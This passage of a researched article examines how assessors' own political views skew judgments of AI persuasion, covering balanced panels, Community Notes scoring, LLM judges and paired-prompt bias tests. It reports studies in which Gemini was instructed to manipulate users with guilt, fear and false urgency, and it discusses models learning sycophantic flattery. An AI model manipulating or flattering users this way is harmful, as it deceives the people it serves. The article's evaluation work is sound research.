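- for the chatbot arguing against it: 4.0*p* + 4.8(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*p* − 0.6. The general rule behind this is

apparent gap = direction effect + (2*p* − 1) × agreement effect

where the direction effect is 0.4 and the agreement effect is 1.0. On a panel with 80 per cent supporters, the chatbot arguing for an increase looks a full point fairer than the other. On a balanced panel it looks 0.4 points fairer. With 30 per cent supporters the two chatbots look equally fair, and with 20 per cent the other one is ahead by 0.2. The transcripts are the same every time.

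Recruiting more people doesn't help if *p* stays the same. A panel of a thousand assessors, 800 of them supporters, would only estimate the misleading gap of 1.0 more precisely. But the balance doesn't have to be perfect, since a panel with 55 per cent supporters gives a gap of 0.5, only 0.1 more than a balanced one.

### When equal numbers are not enough

A balanced panel removes the agreement effect from the comparison, but the 0.4-point gap that remains may only mean that supporters are more biased than opponents. In that case, a panel with 30 per cent supporters would give the right answer. To choose that figure, however, a researcher would have to know already that the chatbots had behaved equally well.

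People who are undecided about the minimum wage offer a partial check, because neither chatbot argues for a view they already hold. If they also rate the chatbot arguing for an increase 0.4 points higher, its conduct was probably better, or everyone shares a slant in its favour. If they rate the two equally, unequal bias is a more likely explanation for the gap. Some people who call themselves undecided lean towards one side, so it is best to ask about their views in more than one way.

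Researchers often balance panels by party because party is easy to ask about, but it can be a poor guide to people's views on a particular issue. Suppose 90 per cent of the Democrats and 40 per cent of the Republicans on a panel want a higher minimum wage. If the panel had equal numbers from each party, 65 per cent of its members would be supporters, and the apparent gap would be 0.7 instead of 0.4. Recruiting people by their views on the question itself is safer.

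Balancing a panel also doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* discusses a classic example of crowd wisdom, in which Francis Galton found that the average of fairgoers' guesses at an ox's weight was almost exactly right. The article points out that an ox gains nothing by hiding its weight, whereas people design false stories to deceive. Manipulation can mislead a panel in the same way. If a chatbot invents a plausible statistic, supporters and opponents may both believe it, and a balanced panel will then call the conversation fair.

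Finally, one side may be right about the facts. Suppose the best evidence gives the chatbot's figure for restaurant employment a 90 per cent chance of being true. Supporters put the chance at 90 per cent and opponents at 50, so a balanced panel says 70. On a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the panel's error is 0.17 bits, compared with 0 for the supporters and 0.53 for the opponents. Chang (2024) explains in *EVINCE* that the error of two averaged predictions is never larger than the average of their errors, but it can still be worse than the error of the better prediction. Averaging is therefore sensible when nobody can tell which side is right, but a checkable claim should go to a fact-checker instead of a vote.

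### Balanced crowds and news articles

Balanced panels have done well at judging facts. Allen, Arechar and colleagues used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking (*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, 2021). Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines.

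The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When participants could see who had published an article, the average rating from a politically balanced group of eight correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 people the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Naming the publisher helped slightly, presumably because a publisher's record is evidence of whether an article is true.

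Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a group of 26 Democrats was not significantly closer to the fact-checkers than a balanced group of the same size. Part of each person's error is random and averages out in a large enough group. If the fact-checkers were right, including the less accurate side did little to reduce the group's accuracy. However, about 70 per cent of Republicans think fact-checkers are biased, according to a survey that Allen and colleagues cite.

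The crowds did worse on harder cases. Groups of 26 rated a random true article above a random untrue one at least 90 per cent of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, but only 74 to 78 per cent of the time when they disagreed. Verdicts on persuasion are probably more like those on the disputed articles, since even philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Allen and colleagues expect any deliberate partisan distortion to cancel out because it would be about equally strong on both sides. They note that America's two parties are similar in size and warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority.

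Raters' party hardly matters on some questions. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) paid 749 online workers to classify 10,502 political articles from 15 American news outlets. The workers judged whether each article was positive, neutral or negative towards Democrats, and separately towards Republicans. Their ratings did not correlate with their own party. If they had reacted like the students who watched the Beirut coverage, Democrats would have rated the articles as further to the right than Republicans did.

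The narrow questions and the workers' political knowledge, which had been tested, may have helped them agree. The material was also mild. Workers saw about two thirds of the news reports in most mainstream outlets as neutral, so the overall result could hide disagreement about the rest. A conversation in which a chatbot shames someone about poverty pay is more likely to divide people.

Opponents can also agree that something is slanted. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) collected 180,126 assessments of 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions from 10,007 Americans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, and both parties thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Harrison (2025), in *Popular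 AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both parties saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats saw one in models from seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

Loyalty to their own side can't explain why Democrats saw a left slant, since it should have made them see the answers as neutral or right-leaning. The agreement between the parties is therefore good evidence that something in the answers made them seem left-leaning, although party also affected how strong the slant seemed. Both parties could still be mistaken. Hall acknowledges that people may consider a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one slanted.

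A slant is also different from unfair persuasion, although the two can overlap. One model's argument for abolishing the death penalty was that an execution rules out a second chance. It left out victims' families and deterrence, much as the minimum-wage chatbot left out small businesses.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The rule for combining a panel's verdicts can matter as much as the panel's composition. In this invented example, assessors judge whether each of three transcripts was fair.

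| Share who call the transcript fair | Supporters | Opponents | Balanced panel | Panel with 80% supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest case for an increase | 90% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| Case for an increase that shames the user | 90% | 20% | 55% | 76% |
| Clumsy but honest case against an increase | 52% | 58% | 55% | 53% |

An average uses everyone's answer, but it can be the same whether both sides have mild doubts or one side is outraged. On a balanced panel, the last two transcripts both score 55 per cent, although four in five opponents object to one of them.

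A *majority vote* passes all three and discards the margin, so 80 per cent counts the same as 55 per cent. It is also very sensitive to small imbalances. If everyone votes for their own side, a panel of six supporters and five opponents will pass every transcript in favour of an increase and fail every one against. If the same 11 people gave ratings like those in the running example, the extra supporter would widen the gap between the two average ratings by only 0.09 points.

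*Reporting each side separately* keeps the information that the first two rules lose. It showed Westwood and his colleagues that Democrats saw a left slant too. A combined average might have looked the same if Republicans had seen a strong slant and Democrats none. Separate reporting is the best choice for research, but a developer who needs a single score to train a model still has to combine the two numbers.

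*Requiring approval from both sides* means a transcript passes only if more than half of each camp calls it fair. The first and third transcripts pass and the second fails, whatever the share of supporters on the panel. But this gives each camp a veto. Assessors usually give their lowest ratings to chatbots on the other side, so the opposing camp tends to decide the result.

The result then depends on how strict that camp is in general. In the running example, the lower of the two camps' averages is 4.2 for the chatbot arguing for an increase and 4.0 for the other chatbot. The 0.2 difference is the direction effect of 0.4 minus the 0.2 by which supporters rate everything more generously. If opponents became stricter on all transcripts, chatbots arguing for an increase would find it harder to pass, even though opponents had not become more partisan. A fair version of the rule has to adjust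 for general leniency before comparing the camps' averages.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement across viewpoints

The social media platform X makes that adjustment in Community Notes, a fact-checking system in which users write short notes correcting misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, an approach known as *bridging*.

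X doesn't ask the raters about their politics. Its algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, give this formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), and the terms are:

- μ is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general;
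- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is;
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is once the other terms are accounted for;
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Only *i*ₙ counts as the note's score. In the original version, a note appeared publicly if it scored at least 0.40 and was classed as unhelpful if it scored −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

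Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and each rater has a viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5. Note A has a score of 0.45 and a nearly neutral viewpoint of 0.1. Note B has a score of 0.15 and a viewpoint of 0.7.

| Predicted rating | Rater at 0.5 | Rater at −0.5 | Average of nine raters at 0.5 and one at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.70 | 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.60 | 0.69 |
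| Note B | 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.70 | 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.35 = 0.00 | 0.63 |

The notes' simple average ratings are close on this lopsided panel, but only Note A qualifies for publication, because most of Note B's popularity comes from raters who share its viewpoint.

The algorithm estimates all these numbers at once by finding values that predict the actual ratings well, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note therefore gets a high score only if people with different viewpoints like it.

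If assessors rated persuasion transcripts this way, *i*ₙ would measure how fair a transcript seemed regardless of whose side it was on. The regression for a swapped-direction study estimates something similar from the assessors' stated views and the directions the researcher assigned. This is more reliable if the researcher knows which disagreement matters. The Community Notes method is useful when nobody has recorded the assessors' views.

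### What happened on X

Wojcik and colleagues compared the method with Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, seeing a note chosen by the new method made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22 per cent for a note chosen by the old rule. Democrats found the new method's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

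The researchers, who all worked at Twitter, used that survey to choose between methods, so it probably overstates how well the chosen method works. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the reduction was 26 per cent, though notes could qualify for this survey with lower scores.

Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that Birdwatch users judged the same kind of content differently depending on their politics, and tended to choose content from the other side to evaluate. Even so, MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets that users had flagged as misleading, at least one fact-checker agreed with the users in 86 per cent of cases. But people who go looking for their opponents' errors tend not to look for their own side's, so a researcher running a panel on persuasion should assign the transcripts rather than let panelists choose them.

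A single left–right scale may not be enough to describe raters' viewpoints. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The first matched left–right politics. The second was largely independent of the first, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and official statistics. Adding the second number improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third added little.

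They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also least divisive on the second dimension, but only 11.7 per cent of those most divisive on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Even so, a panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage could consist entirely of people who trust official statistics. If the chatbot relied on such statistics, everyone on the panel might consider that fair, while people who distrust the government would have seen an appeal to a discredited authority. Researchers should ask assessors about such attitudes as well as about wages.

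Demanding agreement across viewpoints also means rejecting a lot of good work. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite figures showing that X published only 8.3 per cent of the notes that users submitted, after an average delay of 26 hours. To find out how many good notes the Community Notes algorithm misses, they ran it on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. With realistically sparse ratings, over 40 per cent of the helpful notes went unpublished in every scenario. When the simulated raters differed widely in leniency, the figure passed 80 per cent.

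In a smaller simulation, 2,000 raters without strong political divisions each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm missed only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones. This suggests a research panel could avoid much of the problem by having every assessor rate every transcript.

A field test by Li and Bakker (2026), reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, shows how missing ratings can distort a comparison. They compared 1,614 notes that their language model wrote on X, labelled as AI-written, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. After adjustment for the rater and the note, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Yet X published a smaller share of the AI notes (13 per cent) than of the human notes (18 per cent).

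The AI's notes usually appeared later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The penalty on large values pulls the scores of rarely rated notes towards zero. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18). Developers who score transcripts this way should collect the same number of ratings for each transcript, or its score will partly reflect how many people rated it.

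They should also decide in advance when to stop collecting ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines notes that X displayed and later withdrew. Ratings from people unlike a note's usual supporters seem to have lowered these notes' helpfulness scores. Those raters may have found real faults or voted for their side, and the ratings alone can't show which.

### Independent judgment or discussion

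Discussing a transcript before giving verdicts can make assessors more or less accurate. If one assessor noticed that the chatbot had given the user a false deadline, telling the others would improve their answers. But one persuasive assessor can also talk the others into the same mistake, and averaging the verdicts can't remove an error that everyone shares.

Chang gives a formula for debates between language models that also applies to people. Let *q* be the share of verdicts that are right before the discussion, *r* the share of wrong verdicts that discussion corrects and *f* the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Then

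change in accuracy = (1 − *q*)*r* − *qf*

If 80 per cent of verdicts are right at first, and discussion corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones but spoils 10 per cent of the right ones, accuracy falls by two percentage points, because six points are gained and eight are lost. The more accurate the assessors are at first, the fewer wrong verdicts there are to correct and the more right ones there are to spoil. Growing agreement does not show that discussion has improved accuracy, because people can converge on a wrong answer.

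Discussion may also turn into arguing for a side, which made people more partisan in Little and Nunnari's second study. Community Notes also gives some weight to independence. When its original system checked a rater's reliability, it counted only ratings made before the rater could see and copy the result.

Assessors could first rate each transcript alone, then read the sentences that others have marked as faults, without seeing their names or verdicts, and rate it again. The researcher would keep both ratings. If some transcripts include planted faults, such as a contradicted deadline, the researcher can measure *r* and *f* directly. To find out whether discussion reduces partisan bias, the researcher would compare the agreement effect before and after it, and have another group reread the transcripts alone as a control.

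Some panels use a third person to settle disagreements instead. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts independently judged whether AI answers were politically neutral, and a senior expert decided when they disagreed. The two experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for which way an answer leaned. But agreement doesn't rule out a shared slant. If the two came from opposing sides, the senior expert's politics would matter most in the cases that divide people. Sending those cases to a larger balanced panel would avoid giving one person the deciding vote.

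### Weighting an uneven pool

Researchers often can't recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents. If 80 supporters and 20 opponents sign up, researchers can give each camp half the total weight by counting each supporter as 0.625 of a person and each opponent as 2.5. The apparent gap in the running example then falls from 1.0 to 0.4, as it would on a balanced panel.

The price is precision. If ratings vary equally within both camps, *n* assessors with a share *p* of supporters are worth only

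4*p*(1 − *p*)*n*

assessors on a balanced panel. The 100 people in the example are worth 64. With 95 supporters and 5 opponents, they would be worth 19, and half the result would depend on five people. Weighting also can't make those five typical. Opponents who join a panel full of supporters may be unusually moderate, or unusually keen to argue.

A panel with equal numbers from each side can still be unbalanced if some assessors submit many more ratings than others. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active raters on X are more politically polarised than the rest, and suggests limiting how many ratings they can submit or giving them less weight. On a smaller panel, a researcher can assign everyone the same number of transcripts. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can average each person's ratings before averaging across their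 side, so that the most active assessors don't count for more than the others.

Researchers also need a way to exclude careless or dishonest assessors. The original Birdwatch algorithm dropped raters if fewer than 66 per cent of their early ratings matched the provisional result. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a filter of this kind worked well while saboteurs, who consistently marked down helpful notes, were rare. Once saboteurs made up about 12 per cent of raters, they shifted the consensus enough to escape the filter, and no helpful notes got through.

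On an uneven panel, such a filter could also remove honest people from the smaller side because they disagree with the larger one. It is safer to test assessors on matters that don't depend on their politics, such as whether they notice that a chatbot has contradicted its own deadline. These tests should include equal numbers of chatbots from each side, because assessors will probably notice the contradiction sooner when an opponent makes it.

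## How current AI persuasion studies handle assessors' views

Researchers who study AI persuasion already collect judgments of how the systems behave, usually by having a language model read the text and sometimes by having people check a sample. Testing those judgments for partisan bias requires knowing who the assessors were, what they thought about the disputed question, and whether they judged persuasion toward both sides of it.

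Four recent evaluations differ on all three points. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in conversations between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and members of the public. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored conversations in which one language model advised another that was playing a human user. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to requests from opposing political sides. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a similar test at the Center for AI Safety and used the same idea to train a model.

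| Study | Main judge | Judge's own views | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | LLM, checked against experts and lay people | not reported | yes, but cue rates not reported by direction |
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o, checked against 14 people | not reported | no matched pairs |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked against other models | not reported | yes, in pairs |
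| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | policy preferences measured in a separate test | yes, in pairs |

None of the four studies estimated how much assessors' own views affected their judgments, so there is still little direct evidence on how far assessors favour their own side when they judge AI persuasion.

### Manipulative cues in conversations about policy

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy experiments, 3,603 people rated a proposal from 0 to 100, then either read arguments on cards or talked to Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini had hidden instructions to win participants over to one side. For some participants, the researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques, while for others they gave it only the goal and told it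 not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

An LLM judge then searched every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, such as scapegoating a group
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- social conformity pressure
- false urgency or scarcity

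The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Yet the instructions to manipulate did not make it significantly better at changing people's minds on policy, and conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to change fewer minds. Measuring how many people a chatbot persuades therefore can't replace judging how it persuades them.

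The cue rates depend on the judge's accuracy. To test it, Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 model replies from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, plus others from experts and their own team. The judge was 94.8 per cent accurate on clear examples that at least two outside experts had labelled. It matched people's labels only 57.3 per cent of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

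Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the LLM judge and −0.046 between the experts and lay people. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable definition of the cues than lay people do, but the support is weak because 0.15 is also close to chance. Low agreement was to be expected, since the hard set contained no obviously innocent replies, but borderline cases like these are also where an assessor's politics could influence the judgment most.

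The researchers describe the experts' fields of study but not any annotator's politics. Some of their definitions make this a serious gap. An appeal to fear, for example, involves "exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones". In the Indian experiment on a national minimum wage, the petition for opponents warned of mass layoffs and business closures. If Gemini gave the same warning, a supporter of the policy might call it exaggerated, while an opponent might call it a fair description of the risk. If most annotators had been supporters, an LLM judge that shared their slant would have looked accurate.

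Gemini argued for each policy with some participants and against it with others, but the researchers report cue rates by instruction and by country, not by direction. Publishing the rates by direction would be an easy first check for bias in the judge, although a difference could also arise because Gemini behaved differently when arguing for a policy than when arguing against it.

### Human scores that barely agree

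The human scores in CogManip vary even more. Yue and colleagues mainly used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate scenarios from a few hand-written examples, then screened the results themselves. They kept 1,000 scenarios, a fifth of them about contested social issues, and had 13 models play the adviser in each. GPT-4o played the user and also judged the 13,000 conversations, scoring each from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150. The judge could read the adviser's written reasoning as well as its replies, which gave it evidence of intent that a transcript alone seldom provides.

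Fourteen annotators, working in pairs, scored 1,680 of the conversations by the same rules. The AI judge's totals fell mostly between 20 and 40, whereas some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. Even annotators who scored the same conversations used the scale differently. The researchers therefore standardised each annotator's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them with the judge's. The correlation was then 0.459, so the human and AI scores shared about 21 per cent of their variation.

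Yue and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. It rules out chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained, probably in part because the annotators were inconsistent. The judge was also told not to give zeros lightly, because even one extra sentence of sympathy could be manipulative. This instruction may have raised its scores for mild conversations.

Standardising scores corrects for an annotator's general strictness, but not for partisan bias. Suppose an annotator gives chatbots on their own side 30 points for manipulation and equally manipulative chatbots on the other side 50. After standardising, the second group still scores as more manipulative. Detecting this bias would require the annotators' views and matched conversations arguing each side. Yue and colleagues report that the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and were trained, but don't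 report their opinions on the issues.

Datasets in related research often lack information about annotators too. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets in which people or websites had rated arguments for qualities such as logic and persuasiveness. They found a record of annotators' political views for three datasets and of their stance on the issue for five. For 45, they found no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

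Only 24 of the datasets include each annotator's individual ratings. The rest report only averages, so even if the annotators were later identified, their ratings couldn't be matched to them to estimate an agreement effect. Three datasets exclude annotators whose ratings were inconsistent with their colleagues', which is risky when the panel's views are unevenly split.

For a 2018 dataset, equal numbers of liberals and conservatives judged the effectiveness of 1,000 American newspaper editorials. The published dataset lists each annotator's politics alongside the ratings. Researchers collecting AI persuasion transcripts could recruit and report on annotators in the same way, but ask them to judge fairness instead of effectiveness.

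To measure how much the choice of annotators matters, Romberg and colleagues also compared experts' and students' ratings of the same 304 online arguments on a scale from 1 to 3. A model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average for each argument would miss the students' average by 0.69 points, about a third of the scale's range. These groups differed in expertise rather than politics, but a model trained on one political camp's ratings could fail to match the other camp's in the same way.

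### Tests that swap the side a model has to argue

*Paired-prompt* tests come closest to a swapped-direction design. The tester asks a model for the same kind of help on opposing sides of an issue, such as an essay for a higher minimum wage and an essay against one, and compares the answers. Anthropic ran this test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for *even-handedness*, or whether the two answers were similar in engagement, depth and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views and refused to help.

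Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

Phan and colleagues looked for subtler differences, because they think a model can favour one side through selective caveats and word choice without stating an opinion. Their test, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, uses 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the American left and one with the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to say why each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, wording each request in five ways, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and criticised particular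 laws and movements instead.

GPT-5.5 also judged the answers, on two measures:

- *Sentiment Consistency* is how similar the rhetoric and framing are in the two answers. The judge reads them together and looks for 38 techniques, including cherry-picking, loaded words and stricter demands for proof from one side.
- *Helpfulness Consistency* is how directly and fully the model does what the user asked. The judge scores each answer separately, and the researchers average the scores.

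They also ran Anthropic's test on several of the same models.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency (%) | Helpfulness Consistency (%) | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

Three of these models look nearly even-handed on one test and quite inconsistent on the other. The scores don't contradict each other, because the tests cover different subjects and apply different standards. But a developer could give a very different impression of a model by choosing which score to publish.

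The two consistency measures also have weaknesses. Because Helpfulness Consistency is an average, a model that scored 100 per cent on left-wing subjects and 50 on right-wing ones would get 75, the same as a model that scored 75 on both. Sentiment Consistency is a valid measure of bias only if the two subjects in a pair deserve similar treatment. The pairs include Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz, and Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel. Someone who thinks one senator has a worse record will see a harsher answer about that senator as accurate rather than biased. Requests to argue for and against a single policy avoid some of this problem.

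Paired tests measure symmetry, so they can miss unfair pressure that is applied equally to both sides. The two invented minimum-wage chatbots both put unfair pressure on their users, but they could do well on a paired test because they treat those users almost identically, down to the remark about what decent people would be ashamed of.

A test that scores answers one at a time could catch that. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation does this. It checks single responses for five kinds of bias but doesn't compare how helpful a model is to each side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's testing found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. But scoring answers separately can miss bias that shows only when they are compared. GPT-5.5's caution about Islam might look sensible to anyone who had not also read its answer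 about Christianity. Developers need both kinds of test. For persuasion, they need to run them on whole conversations, since Anthropic and Phan and colleagues tested only single replies.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues also turned their measures into a training method. They started with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts rewarded it simply for being helpful. For each topic in the other half, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer in advance. Gemini then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two *anchors*, and the reward was

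reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

The balance score is highest at 3, the midpoint. Multiplying the scores means a perfectly balanced but useless answer earns nothing. Without that rule, the model could learn to hedge or refuse whenever politics came up.

Training raised Qwen's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1, higher than any of the leading models tested. The improvement carried over to Anthropic's test, where Qwen's score rose from 82 to 98 per cent. Instructions alone worked less well. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness raised its Sentiment Consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3 to 52.4.

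No person had to label anything as left-wing or right-wing, so human partisan bias could not enter at that step. The standard comes instead from the model that writes the anchors. On a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), if Gemini's left-leaning answer sat at −4 and its right-leaning one at 8, training would reward answers near 2 as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked anchors from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they have not tried anchors that people wrote and labelled. A balanced panel of people from both sides could usefully check whether the two anchors for each topic seem equally partisan.

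### Language models as judges

A language model that replaces human assessors may judge one side more leniently, even though it doesn't belong to a party. Comparing several models shows how far the results depend on the choice of judge. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on about 92 per cent of individual pairs when grading even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time.

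Those percentages are high partly because most pairs pass. Two graders who each approved 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The overall scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave the models correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for acknowledging opposing views.

The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was politely neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked both kinds as failing. The graders had the same written definition of even-handedness but apparently weighted its parts differently, as people do.

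Phan and colleagues found that judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. They therefore trained with Gemini as the judge and evaluated with GPT-5.5, and they report that the ranking of models stays the same when other leading models judge. This makes it unlikely that the trained model merely learned what Gemini scores highly. But the judges could still all share a slant, as human assessors who agree with each other could.

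Some evidence suggests that AI judges' assessments could have a political slant. Phan and colleagues had several models choose repeatedly between American policy proposals, then placed them on a scale alongside simulated politicians. The simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and the simulated Donald Trump scored 9.7. GPT-5.5, the judge in their main results, scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0 and Grok 4.3 scored 3.0. These scores measure policy preferences, and a judge with strong preferences could still apply a rule fairly.

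A study by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas, which Phan and colleagues describe, is closer to judging conduct. Language models were more likely to classify a hypothetical incident as terrorism when the perpetrator was right-wing rather than left-wing, and when the perpetrator was Muslim rather than Christian. The second result contrasts with GPT-5.5's answers, which were protective of Islam, so a model's general leaning is a poor guide to how it will judge a particular case.

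The swapped-direction design can also test LLM judges. With only one judge, a researcher can't tell whether a chatbot behaved worse in one direction or the judge was biased against that direction. Two judges with opposing preferences on the issue, perhaps GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, could rate the same pairs of transcripts. If each rated the transcripts arguing for its own side higher, that would suggest an agreement effect in the models, but it would not show how large the effect is in people.

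### From ratings of answers to ratings of persuasion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. Models trained on such ratings can learn to tell users what they want to hear. Flattery remains common. In CogManip, winning trust through excessive empathy or praise was among the three strategies that Yue and colleagues' judge scored highest, though this doesn't prove that human ratings caused the flattery. Someone who prefers an agreeable answer also wouldn't necessarily excuse a chatbot for manipulating a stranger into the same opinion.

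Akbulut and colleagues collected most of the data needed for a first estimate of that second tendency. They recorded each participant's opinion of the policy before the conversation, and Gemini sometimes argued for the participant's side and sometimes against it. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the chatbot had given "a balanced and objective perspective". The average was 3.70 when Gemini had only a goal and 3.50 when it also had instructions to manipulate. The researchers report these averages by topic area and type of instruction, but don't separate participants who heard their own side from those who heard the other.

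Separating them would fill in all four cells of the table in the minimum-wage example. But these participants each rated a conversation they had just taken part in, and some had changed their minds by the end, so they were not assessors. A swapped-direction study would give a better estimate if it showed the same transcripts to new people and asked them whether the chatbot had persuaded the user fairly.
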